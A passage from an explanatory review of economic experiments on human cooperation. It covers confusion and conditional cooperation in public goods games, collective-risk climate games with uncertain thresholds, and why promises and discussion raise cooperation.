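Showing players their own earnings as well as the others' contributions made a difference. This is hard to explain by conditional cooperation alone, because players who understand the game can calculate their earnings from the contributions. Perhaps players who understood the payoffs thought more about money when they kept seeing their earnings on the screen. But the same students had played one round with computers beforehand, and 82 percent of them contributed, at an average of 41 percent of their tokens. Afterwards, only a quarter correctly said that the most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend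 on what the others contribute. Asked about their motives, 54 percent said they had mainly wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 28 percent said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes.

Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, then tested the restart effect under new conditions. It disappeared when players' contributions were invisible to their groupmates. He interprets this as evidence of strategic behavior, since a selfish player gains nothing by setting an example that nobody can see. But a hopeful conditional cooperator would have no reason to set one either, so this result fits both explanations. The effect still occurred when people knew that their groupmates were computers programmed to replicate human decisions, which is harder to explain by kindness.

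In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained players more thoroughly and required them to answer every question correctly before starting. By the researchers' own measure, at most 4 percent still misunderstood the game. Players contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining contributions to computers may come mainly from social norms, which would make them a poor measure of confusion.

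Two letters in the same journal disputed this conclusion. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74 percent of the players in the second experiment had passed the quiz but failed the question used in the 2016 study. Wang and colleagues had asked how much to contribute to maximize one's own earnings if the others contribute 30 units, whereas the 2016 question asked whether the best amount depends on what the others contribute. Someone who understands the game should get both right. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that it is impossible to tell whether the training reduced confusion without a comparison group that received ordinary instructions. Replying to the first letter, Wang and colleagues argued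 that experimenters should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

Other experiments with such a comparison group don't settle the matter either. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which choices would earn the most for themselves and which would earn the most for the group. This had no significant effect on their tables, or on what they contributed and expected in a repeated game. But explaining a game does not guarantee that people understand it. In an online experiment reported in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, 43 percent of people who read short instructions could say which choices were best for themselves and for the group, compared with 32 percent of those who read long instructions with worked examples.

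The evidence is mixed. In Lausanne, students contributed 41 percent when playing with computers and just under half in their first round with people, so confusion could account for most of the opening contributions there, unless people carry their social habits over to computers. Confusion is a worse explanation for why Wang's well-trained players contributed more when their groupmates were human. In any case, part of the decline that experimenters once attributed to disappointment probably comes from players learning that contributing costs them money.

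### Known last rounds and experienced players

The effect of experience with a known ending on cooperation is clearer in prisoner's dilemmas than in public goods games, because each player responds to only one partner. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed earlier experiments and ran a new one in which people played many such games, each with a fixed number of rounds. With practice, players learned to cooperate as long as their partner did, until some round near the end, and then to defect. In pairs that cooperated, the first defection came earlier as the players gained experience. Defection thus spread back from the last round, as backward induction predicts, but slowly and through trial and error. Players cooperated more at the outset when the payoffs and the length of the game made cooperation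 more valuable.

Experience can instead increase cooperation if nobody knows which round will be the last. Pedro Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ended prisoner's dilemmas at random. As players gained experience, they cooperated more where another round was likely and mutual cooperation paid well, and less where neither was true. In larger groups, hiding the end may not be enough. Andreoni cites two public goods experiments in which contributions declined even though players did not know how long the game would last. Players in a pair can withdraw cooperation from the person who defected, but in a public goods game they can only withdraw it from the whole group, including those who are still contributing.

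The rival explanations imply different behavior in people who have played many times. If confusion is the main cause of early contributions, experienced players should start low and stay low, and a restart should eventually have no effect. Isaac and Walker's experienced players opened with high contributions, which counts against this, though one earlier session may not be enough practice. In Lausanne, students playing with computers still contributed between 27 and 35 percent after nine rounds. If strategic players are the main cause, experienced groups should cooperate early, stop near a known end, and stop sooner each time they play, as Embrey and colleagues found in pairs.

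If most people are conditional cooperators, the outcome depends on the expectations they bring with them. People who have seen cooperation decline several times might begin more cautiously, but a group whose members trusted one another to match contributions in full could in principle keep cooperating. This assumes that experience doesn't reduce people's willingness to match. Fischbacher and Gächter had participants in half their sessions fill in the tables after the ten rounds instead of before, and the answers were no different. But Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite a 2020 experiment by Luciano Andreozzi and colleagues in which people became less inclined to cooperate conditionally as they gained experience.

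### How far talk slows the decline

Some groups that could communicate kept their contributions up for many rounds, including Isaac and Walker's groups and those that used email. A leader's suggestion alone, however, soon lost its effect. Fischbacher and Gächter themselves say that communication can sustain cooperation, as can punishment and well-designed institutions.

Their account also suggests that talk has a lasting effect only if it closes the gap between what people expect others to give and what they give themselves, for instance by getting them to agree on a number that each feels bound to contribute. Suppose a discussion convinces everyone in the simplified example that the others will contribute all 20 tokens, but each still contributes only three quarters of what they expect. Contributions then start at 15 instead of 7.5, but they fall by a tenth each round as before and reach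 5.8 in round ten. Greater optimism alone therefore delays the fall to any given level by about seven rounds. Contributions held steady in the email groups, which suggests that conversation sometimes closes the gap.

Confusion is unlikely to explain cooperation after such conversations. Ostrom's players typically worked out the best total for the group together, and most then kept to it although cheating paid much better. Some broke their agreements, more often when they could meet only once.

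## The case that cooperation turns on how certain the danger is

Some economists think that people's willingness to keep agreements matters less than whether they gain by breaking them. A threshold can remove the temptation to break them, as it did in the four-player example, if the players know where it is. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg concluded from a series of experiments that groups usually avert a catastrophe when they know what threshold triggers it, and almost never do when the threshold is very uncertain.

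People facing a danger may not know whether the loss will happen, how large it will be, or how much it would take to prevent it. These kinds of uncertainty have quite different effects on cooperation.

### Paying to avoid a probable loss

The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Hurlstone and colleagues later borrowed its basic rules, which gave six players 40 units of currency each and ten rounds to collect 120. In each round of the 2008 game, players put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then saw what the others had given. They could not talk to each other or get their contributions back. If a group fell short, its members had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the group. They knew this probability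 from the start.

Reaching the target costs each player €20 if they share the burden equally. Whether this is worth paying depends on the probability of loss.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Earnings if everyone gives €20 | Expected earnings if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

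Members of the groups with a 10 percent risk could expect to earn more by taking the risk than by paying, so it is not useful to call their result a failure to cooperate. At 50 percent, paying and gambling are worth the same on average. Only the groups with a 90 percent risk had much to gain from reaching the target, and half of them missed it, although their accounts held €118 on average. Players in a group that falls just short give up about half their money and still face the full risk. A probable loss evidently motivates people, but players who cannot communicate often fail to coordinate even when they are willing to pay.

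A single loss at the end of the game may be too remote to motivate cooperation. Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, tested this with 540 students in Nottingham, who played for money at a 90 percent risk of loss and could not communicate. A third of the groups played the ordinary game. In another third, every member lost £1 whenever the group was behind schedule after rounds two, four, six and eight. In the remaining groups, these losses rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16. Keeping to the schedule cost nothing extra, because the money counted towards the final target. Only 9 of the 30 groups with small losses and 12 of the 30 with rising losses stayed on schedule throughout. Most groups in each version reached the final target, and the losses along the way made no significant difference.

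Milinski and Innocenti blame the 190 players who gave less than their £20 share and left the others to make up the shortfall. A known target makes this kind of exploitation possible. Suppose a player has already given £20 and the group is £4 short in the last round. Paying the £4 and keeping £16 is much better than a 10 percent chance of keeping £20. Fair players often paid more, but they could not cover the gap when too many people held back. Part of this result follows from the definitions, since a group cannot miss £120 unless somebody gives less than £20. But players' first-round choices also predicted their total contributions fairly well, which suggests that some people set out to give little and stuck to it.

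### Pledges when the loss is a coin toss

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added pledges and unequal wealth to the game. Their 240 students faced a 50 percent risk. The computer made everyone's contributions in the first three rounds. In half the groups it took €2 a round from each player. In the others it took €4 a round from three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones. The rich players in these groups began round four with €40 and the poor with €28. Every group had €36 in its account at that point. In some groups, players could also announce how much they intended to give, before round four and again after round seven.

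| Groups reaching the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These differences are large, but they come from few groups. If pledges had no effect, a gap in their favor at least as big as the one between 2 and 6 would arise 8.5 percent of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5 percent. Across all 40 groups, 13 of 20 succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without, which lowers the figure to about 5.6 percent. The test is also lenient because it doesn't account for the possibility that pledges do harm.

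These groups are not directly comparable with Milinski's, only one of which succeeded at the same risk, because the three automatic rounds changed the payoffs. After those rounds, a player in an equal group had €34 left and could expect €17 by giving nothing more. Giving another €14 secured €20 if the others did the same. This head start may explain why even silent groups did better than Milinski's.

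Players took their pledges seriously. In the last three rounds, groups with unequal wealth pledged €32.60 on average and gave €31.80, and groups with equal wealth gave slightly more than they had pledged. Players whose contributions fell further short of their pledges were less likely to be in a successful group. Success in the unequal groups depended a lot on how much the rich gave at first. They gave an average of €3.17 in round four in groups that went on to succeed, and €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor members of the successful groups had paid about €20 each. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor players but only 62 percent of the rich ones agreed that the rich should have given more during the rounds they controlled. Disputes about how much each player should give can evidently make a group fail even when everyone knows the target.

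### Uncertain size and uncertain location

Barrett and Dannenberg separated uncertainty about the threshold from uncertainty about the loss in their 2012 experiment, the poker-chip game in which groups of ten needed 150 chips to avoid losing €15 each. Before contributing, every player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, and everyone saw these announcements. Each group played only once for money. The experiment had 400 students, 100 in each of four versions of the game. In the first, players knew both the threshold and the loss. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the fourth, both were uncertain.

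Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe, but none of the 20 groups without that knowledge did. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. All ten groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss avoided the catastrophe, compared with eight of the ten that knew both.

The payoffs explain why the size of the loss mattered so little. Suppose nine players contribute 15 chips each and the tenth contributes none. The tenth player saves €6 on chips and forgoes 75 cents in returns from the joint project, a gain of €5.25. But the group then misses the threshold, which costs that player at least €10, so free riding leaves the player worse off wherever the loss falls in its range. Had the loss ranged from €0 to €10, its average of €5 would have been less than the gain. Milinski's result differed because he reduced the expected loss when he lowered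 the probability of a loss, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average at €15.

### Where the dilemma returns

An uncertain threshold weakens the incentive itself. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty it takes. Say the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range that is R chips wide, and the group is about to contribute enough to be completely safe. One player considers withdrawing a single expensive chip. That saves its cost, c = €1, and forgoes its return from the project, b = €0.05, for a net gain of €0.95. It also raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/R. With a loss of X = €15, the added risk costs the player X/R on average. Leaving the chip in is therefore worthwhile only if

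X/R ≥ c − b, or R ≤ X/(c − b) = 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8.

If the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips, full safety is a Nash equilibrium and the players face an assurance game. If it is wider, contributing nothing is the only equilibrium, even though everyone would be better off if the group made itself safe.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with threshold ranges of 10, 20 and 30 chips, all centered on 150. Each version had 100 new students. They compared the results with the 2012 groups that had faced a known threshold of 150 or a range from 100 to 200. The second column below gives X/R, the value of the last chip's protection to the player who buys it. The last column gives the share of players who contributed at least as much as they had pledged.

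| Threshold | Protection from the last chip | Chips needed for safety | Average group total | Outcome for ten groups | Pledges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 150 | 151 | 8 safe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 155 | 154 | 4 safe, 6 with a 30 to 80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 160 | 117 | None with any chance | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 165 | 113 | None with any chance | 46% |
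| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 200 | 77 | 1 with a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the theory predicted. The change in incentives that caused this was small. With a range of 10, withdrawing an expensive chip from a safe total costs the player 55 cents on average. With a range of 20, it earns the player 20 cents. A player who was supposed to contribute 16 chips and withdrew all six expensive ones would gain only €1.20. But average totals fell from 154 chips to 117, and even the best group with a range of 20 ended at 139, one short of the lowest possible threshold.

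The groups with a range of 10 faced an extra difficulty, because ten people cannot split 155 chips equally. Nearly half of them proposed a total of 160, and about half pledged 16 each. Four of the groups made themselves completely safe.

The theory predicts outcomes better than it predicts individual choices. It predicts that selfish players would contribute nothing in the three wider ranges, but the actual players contributed quite a lot, though less as the range widened. Cheap chips, at 10 cents each, account for much of this, and about a third of players in the two widest ranges bought exactly ten. The pattern also resembles what happens in public goods games. With a range of 20, an expensive chip returns 80 cents to its buyer (75 from protection and 5 from the project) and €8 to the group. With a range of 100, it returns at most 20 cents to the buyer. The uncertain threshold turns the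 game into a public goods game whose marginal per capita return falls as uncertainty grows, and people usually contribute less when that return is lower.

Misjudgment is a less likely explanation. In earlier experiments, people who shared a resource of unknown size tended to overestimate it and take too much. But when Barrett and Dannenberg asked their players to guess the threshold, the average guess was within one chip of 150 in every version with uncertainty. The players' attitudes to risk did not predict their contributions either.

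People contribute more when they know of a danger, even if nobody knows exactly where it lies. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, also ran the game without any threshold, so that chips paid only their ordinary return. Groups contributed 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200. The threat raised contributions by more than half but gave these groups almost no protection.

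### What happened to the pledges

Players promised just as much when they were less likely to keep their promises. The average pledge was between 14.7 and 15.8 chips in all five versions. It was highest in the version with the widest range, where players contributed only 7.7 chips on average. In the two versions with the most uncertainty, a player's pledge no longer predicted what that player would do.

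The players' reasons for their pledges also changed. With a known threshold, 71 percent said they had mainly wanted to signal their intentions or create trust, and 17 percent had mainly wanted to get others to contribute. With the widest range, the figures were 24 and 66 percent. Using pledges to get others to contribute is the problem Aumann raised about the stag hunt. It seems to have done little harm while keeping a pledge was in the speaker's own interest. When the pledges in a group that knew the threshold added up to fewer than 150 chips, players tended to fill the gap by contributing more than they had promised. With a range of 10, low pledges made some players give more and others give less.

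Players' trust in each other's pledges varied with the incentives. With a known threshold, 47 percent trusted the others "very much" to keep their pledges, but only 10 percent did with the widest range. Their answers about whether they trusted people in general hardly differed. Players were most likely to feel betrayed with a range of 20, where 30 percent felt strongly that others had betrayed their trust. Only 16 percent felt this way with the widest range, probably because fewer had expected the others to keep their pledges.

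These experiments cannot settle whether talk fails once free riding is profitable, because all of the groups exchanged pledges and there were no silent groups to compare them with. The players could also announce only numbers, which is among the least effective kinds of communication. They could not argue, ask for a commitment or complain. Barrett and Dannenberg note that such restricted and anonymous messages work less reliably in a dilemma than in a coordination problem. Ostrom's players also faced a dilemma, and open discussion helped them a great deal.

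### Repeated play and early warnings

Playing only once also makes pledges harder to trust, since nobody can check whether the others are keeping theirs. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, studied uncertainty about the threshold in the ten-round game with 180 students. Groups that fell short of the threshold lost 90 percent of their remaining money, and players could propose a group target before rounds one and six. All groups succeeded when they knew the threshold was €120. In a second version, the threshold was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240, and contributions were lower and more erratic.

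In a third version, the players did not know the probabilities. One student went to another room and distributed 52 balls among the 13 possible thresholds however he or she liked, without knowing what the balls were for. A ball drawn at the end decided the threshold. Economists call this ambiguity, and people generally dislike it more than a risk with known odds. Dannenberg and colleagues found that ambiguity did more harm than known odds. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some other experiments found the same effect, while others found no significant difference.

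Hurlstone and colleagues repeated the version with a known threshold and the version with known odds, adding individual pledges before rounds one and six. They also tested whether a warning halfway through could rescue a group. Groups in this test began with a threshold anywhere between $0 and $240. In round six, they unexpectedly learned a narrower range, which was $84 to $156 for some groups and $108 to $132 for others.

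| What players knew about the threshold | Average group total | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $84 to $156 from round six | $109 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 from round six | $124 | 61% |

The imprecise warning had no measurable effect, but groups that received the precise one contributed significantly more than groups that received no warning. They also had a higher chance of success, 61 percent against 42, but the difference was not statistically significant with ten groups in each version. The gap between pledges and contributions again widened with uncertainty, so Barrett and Dannenberg's finding about pledges is not limited to games played once.

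The collapse, however, was much milder, and the groups' 42 percent chance of safety was close to the best they could sensibly aim for. When the threshold may be as high as $240, which is all the money the group has, guaranteeing safety would leave nothing to protect. To maximize its members' expected earnings, a group should contribute about $107 and accept a 56 percent risk. A group of selfish players would contribute about $11. The actual groups contributed $101 on average, and those of Dannenberg and colleagues contributed almost exactly the same number of euros. The players faced a dilemma, because an extra dollar bought its contributor only about 9 cents' worth of protection, yet they cooperated almost fully. They remained exposed mainly because uncertainty made safety expensive.

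Two differences between the designs could explain why Barrett and Dannenberg's groups fared so much worse. Repeated play lets people see whether others are contributing before they risk more of their own money. Also, when the threshold's range starts at zero, every dollar reduces the danger, whereas the first 100 chips or more in the one-round game gave no protection. No experiment described here separates their effects. Contributions in the groups with an uncertain threshold did fall over the ten rounds, as they do in ordinary public goods games.

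Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132, or $22 per person, needed to be safe. The calculation behind the dividing line may explain why. With the threshold somewhere in a range of $24, the last dollar contributed lowers the risk by about 4 percentage points. A player who has $18 left stands to lose 90 percent of it, so that dollar buys protection worth about 68 cents to the player and about $4 to the group.

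### Whether the costs decide the result

Because the dividing line is X/(c − b), no fixed amount of uncertainty rules out cooperation. If the loss is bigger or prevention is cheaper, cooperation can withstand more uncertainty. With a loss of €95 instead of €15, players would in theory have had reason to contribute enough to be safe even when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. These experiments therefore don't show that people must know a threshold to within 10 percent, or any other fixed margin, before they cooperate.

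Barrett and Dannenberg changed only the width of the range, so they tested one part of the formula. The prediction about larger losses remains theoretical. It is hard to test because experimenters can't take people's own money, and a loss of €95 is three times what each player started with.

According to Barrett, countries typically fail to avert a catastrophe if preventing it is worth only a little more than it costs, even when they know the threshold. Milinski's groups with a 50 percent risk knew exactly how much they had to collect, and nine out of ten failed to collect it. Knowing where the danger begins is therefore not always enough, and it may not be necessary when the potential loss is enormous. A selfish person compares the cost of one more contribution with the protection it provides. A precisely known threshold raises the value of that protection, often greatly, because each contribution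 may be the one that saves the group.

When the danger itself does not deter free riders, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that countries create a deterrent by treaty. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade in the controlled substances with countries that have not joined. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest using tariffs in the same way against countries that do too little to cut emissions. Such penalties can turn a dilemma back into an assurance game even if no one locates the threshold more precisely.

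## Why talk changes what people do

Ostrom's players mostly kept agreements they could have profited from breaking, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players dropped their pledges once they could earn more by free riding. Whether these results conflict depends on why talk changes behavior. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. People may dislike breaking promises. Discussion may make them feel part of a group whose welfare matters to them. It may help them judge whom they can trust, or simply help them understand the game.

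Each explanation predicts different limits on the effect of talk. If promises cause the effect, talk should do little when people cannot make them. If group identity is the cause, talk should mainly help those who belong to the group. If people use talk to find trustworthy partners, it should have no effect on people who would defect anyway, and it could even reduce cooperation by exposing them. If talk only improves understanding, clear instructions should work just as well.

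### Better understanding

The last explanation has the least support. Hoenow and Pourviseh found that Namibian villagers who had discussed the public goods game understood it better, but this could not explain their higher contributions. Theory gives little reason to expect otherwise, since a player who understands the game also knows that keeping the tokens pays better. Understanding may matter more in a game like Ostrom's, where the best total was harder to work out.

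### Group identity

Dawes and his colleagues favored group identity as the explanation. In *The Group Discussion Effect*, Meleady, Hopthrow and Crisp (2013) give the figures from the Dawes group's 1977 experiment. Without any talk, 27 percent of people cooperated, compared with 35 percent after an unrelated discussion and 74 percent after a discussion of the dilemma. When each member also declared what they intended to do after discussing the dilemma, 84 percent cooperated, which was not significantly more. Dawes and his colleagues argued that people identify with a group only once they have discussed the problem they share.

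Caporael, Dawes and colleagues (1989) argue in *Selfishness examined* that humans evolved in small groups, which favored people who were good at forming and keeping ties to a group. They reject the idea that people cooperate only for selfish rewards, among which they include a clear conscience. In their experiments, people chose once and anonymously whether to pay towards a bonus that the group would receive only if enough members paid. Only those who kept their money gave selfish reasons for their choice. This is weak evidence about motives, since people who have just been generous can easily describe themselves in flattering terms.

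Meleady and colleagues point out a gap in the argument from the 1977 results. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people favor their own group even when an experimenter formed it on trivial grounds. If trivial grounds are enough to create a group identity, it is unclear why people would have to discuss the dilemma itself. The prisoner's dilemma experiments in *Encouraging cooperation* also showed only weak effects of such groupings.

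Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes (1988) tested the identity explanation in *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation* by varying who would benefit. People considered whether to give up money, believing this would help either their own group or another one. Just before choosing, some learned that the benefit would instead go to the group they had not expected to help. *The Threshold-of-the-Room Effect*, a summary of results for a university course, lists the percentages who cooperated.

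| Who would benefit | No discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Own group throughout | 37% | 79% |
| Own group at first, then the other group | 30% | 59% |
| The other group at first, then own group | 45% | 32% |
| The other group throughout | 20% | 30% |

Discussion more than doubled cooperation when the benefit stayed within the group, but had much less effect when the benefit was always going to outsiders. Both results fit the identity explanation, but those in the middle rows fit it less well. People who had talked about helping their own group still cooperated 59 percent of the time when outsiders benefited instead, about twice as often as people who had not talked. Those who had talked about helping outsiders cooperated less than people who had not talked, even though their own group now stood to gain. Cooperation seems to have depended more on what people had discussed doing than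 on who finally benefited.

Orbell and his colleagues also found that promises were associated with cooperation only in groups where every member promised. In other groups, people who had promised were no more likely to cooperate than people who had not. A unanimous promise may bind people more strongly, but it may also indicate that they already feel like a group.

Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, commitment, and cooperation in social dilemmas*, tested whether talk works by making people care more about the group or by leading them to make promises. In an experiment with 441 female undergraduates, they varied whether groups could talk and how much a cooperative act helped the group. If talk makes people care more about the group, it should increase cooperation more when a contribution helps the group a lot than when it helps only a little. A promise to contribute is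 equally binding in both cases. Discussion had a similar effect however much cooperation helped the group, as the promise explanation predicts. They also found more direct evidence that members made commitments and honored them. However, the test assumes that loyal group members weigh the benefits of helping, and some may help without doing so.

### Keeping one's word, or not letting others down

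People might keep promises because they care about their word, or because they don't want to disappoint someone who relies on it. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) proposed the second explanation, called guilt aversion. In this theory, people feel guilty when they give others less than they believe the others expect. A promise raises the listener's expectations, and the speaker knows this, so breaking the promise would cause more guilt.

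They tested this in a trust game. Player A can end the game immediately, which leaves both players with $5, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can take $14 and leave A with nothing. B can also make a generous choice that pays B $10 and gives A a five-in-six chance of $12, worth $10 on average. Suppose B believes that A puts the probability of the generous choice at p. Then B thinks that A expects 10 × p dollars, and that taking the $14 would disappoint A by that amount. If each dollar of disappointment causes B guilt worth g dollars, B chooses generously when

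14 − g × 10 × p < 10, or g × p > 0.4.

A player with a g of 0.6 is generous only if p is above two thirds. A promise that raises p from 50 to 75 percent would therefore change this player's choice. A player with a g below 0.4 takes the $14 whatever A expects.

When B could write A a message, the share of B players who chose generously rose from 44 to 67 percent, and the share of A players who trusted B rose from 56 to 74 percent. Messages from A to B had no significant effect. Generous B players also thought that more was expected of them, as the theory predicts. In the sessions with messages from B, generous B players guessed on average that A players put the chance of a generous choice at 73 percent, while the other B players guessed 45 percent.

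Players might also keep promises to make a good impression on the experimenter. The replication in *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* used a double-blind procedure to rule this out, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from the original's. But the wording of messages matters a lot. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and these players behaved much as players did without messages.

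People who intend to be generous may assume that others expect it, which would also explain the link between expectations and generosity. To test whether the intention or the belief comes first, Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, changed people's partners after they had made their promises.

His 192 students in Jena chatted in pairs without knowing which of them would get to choose. A random draw then gave one member of each pair the same two options as B, with the payoffs in euros. In half the pairs, the computer replaced the other member with someone from a different pair. Choosers knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier conversation, but the partners did not know whether they had been switched. A chooser could therefore face someone who expected generosity because of another person's promise. Choosers who only want to avoid disappointing others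 should honor that promise as often as their own, while those who care about keeping their own word should honor it less often.

The table shows what choosers did after promising their first partner that they would be generous. The middle column gives the chooser's estimate of how strongly the final partner expected generosity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the final partner had received | Estimated expectation | Generous choices |
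|---|---|---|
| The chooser's own promise | 0.80 | 73% |
| Someone else's promise | 0.76 | 54% |
| No promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Choosers thought that the partners in the first two rows had almost the same expectations, but they were much more generous to partners who had received their own promise. A promise from someone else raised choosers' estimates of what the partner expected but had almost no effect on their behavior. Choosers who had made no promise were generous 52 to 56 percent of the time, whoever their final partner was. People who made promises were therefore no more generous than others, except to the partners they had promised. This is good evidence that a promise can change behavior and is not merely a sign of good intentions.

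Researchers in Rome later got a different result when they used partner switching in Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, where only B can send a message. Bs who had made a promise were generous to 74 percent of their original partners and to 70 percent of new partners who had received someone else's promise, which was not a significant difference. They were generous to 59 percent of new partners who had received no promise. In this experiment, Bs responded to their partners' expectations, and it made little difference whose promise had raised them.

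The Rome researchers suggest that two people who exchange promises have made an informal agreement, which may bind them in a way that a one-sided promise does not. Promises in group discussions of social dilemmas are usually mutual, so Vanberg's result may be the better guide to them. But only one person in each of his pairs had a choice to make, so that person did not have to worry that the other would defect. People probably want both to keep their word and to avoid disappointing others. A variant of Vanberg's experiment with different switching odds supported his conclusion, but Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), who used an unreliable random device to vary expectations, found that people who had made promises were more generous when they would otherwise disappoint someone.

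Letting people make firmer commitments can reduce cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment described in *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers played for an indefinite number of rounds and cooperated less when they could publicly commit to an action.

### Recognizing cooperative partners

Conditional cooperators have another reason to value a conversation, since they may learn from it whether the other person will cooperate. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tried to measure how much this matters. Pairs of students in Amsterdam played a prisoner's dilemma once. Mutual cooperation paid each player 8, mutual defection paid each 4, and a lone defector got 12 while the other player got nothing.

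| When and how the pair met | Players who cooperated |
|---|---|
| In silence for ten seconds, after choosing | 21% |
| In silence for ten seconds, before choosing | 24% |
| For two minutes of talk without promises, before choosing | 43% |
| For two minutes of free talk, before choosing | 77% |

Even the pairs in the first row knew they would meet afterwards, so worries about reputation should have affected all four conditions. The ban on promises covered any statement that could turn out to be a lie depending on the speaker's choice. Players could still discuss the game and get an impression of each other. Seeing the partner without talking had no significant effect, which counts against the idea that people cooperate simply because they have seen the person they might harm.

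Free talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. To divide this rise between the mechanisms, He and colleagues asked players how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. In the three conditions without promises, more optimistic players cooperated more, and players with the same expectations behaved similarly in all three. The researchers used the cooperation rates of equally optimistic players in those conditions to estimate that 62.4 percent of the free-talk players would have cooperated without promises. The actual rate was 14.6 points higher. He and colleagues attribute this difference, about 26 percent of the total rise, to people feeling bound by their promises, and the other 74 percent to players recognizing cooperative partners.

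A promise also makes the listener more optimistic, and the calculation behind the 74 percent counts that optimism as recognition, so the figure does not measure how well people read faces. Talk without promises raised cooperation by 22 points, and permission to make promises added another 34. Most of the increase therefore depended on promises, directly or indirectly. Promises were also good evidence of what a partner would do. Of the 61 players who made a promise, 54 cooperated, compared with 3 of the 13 who made none.

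Players could predict their partners' choices fairly well after talking freely. On average, they put the chance of cooperation 37 points higher for partners who went on to cooperate than for those who went on to defect. Without promises, the gap was 16 points and only marginally significant, and after a silent meeting it was close to zero. But the 74 percent rests on the assumption that players' expectations determined their choices. Someone who has decided to defect may report a low opinion of their partner as an excuse, which would make recognition look more important than it is.

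Another of their results is hard to explain by recognition. They used a separate test to classify players as selfish or social. Selfish players cooperated much less than social ones when they met their partner only after choosing, but the difference shrank or disappeared in the other conditions. The two types had the same average expectations throughout, so greater optimism cannot explain the change among the selfish players. Those who made promises after free talk kept them 84 percent of the time.

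In Namibia, recognition seems to have mattered little. Hoenow and Pourviseh found that discussing the game raised contributions but barely changed people's expectations of each other. They suggest that villagers felt obliged to keep their commitments. The villagers came from small communities and often knew each other, so they may have had less to learn from a conversation than strangers in Amsterdam.

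### When each mechanism should fail

Meleady and colleagues think several mechanisms work together. In their model, group members first come to understand the task and see themselves as a group. They then argue about what to do, reach a consensus and act on it, and each stage adds to cooperation. If the model is right, talk may still help when one mechanism is missing, though less than usual.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Where talk should do little |
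|---|---|---|
| Keeping one's word | The person who promised makes the decision and is free to carry it out | A successor or superior decides |
| Avoiding guilt | The speaker believes that others rely on the promise | Nobody takes such promises seriously |
| Group identity | A common group that includes those who benefit | The benefits go to outsiders |
| Recognizing partners | Revealing cues, such as faces and free conversation, and people who cooperate with cooperators | Players exchange only numbers, or most would defect anyway |
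| Better understanding | Something important that the players have not grasped | Everyone already understands the payoffs |

Most of these conditions were missing or weak in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, where anonymous players could announce only numbers. Guilt aversion fits their results well. Few players trusted the pledges when the threshold was very uncertain, and Charness and Dufwenberg use poker to illustrate that people feel no guilt about a deception everyone expects. But a dislike of breaking one's word could also explain why players broke more pledges as the range of possible thresholds widened, because keeping them became more expensive.

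Competition between the speakers may also weaken the effect of talk. Goeree and Zhang (2013), in *Communication & competition*, found that talk made the outcome of a contracting game more efficient when there was a single agent, but not when agents competed. Each behavioral theory they considered could explain some of their results but not all.

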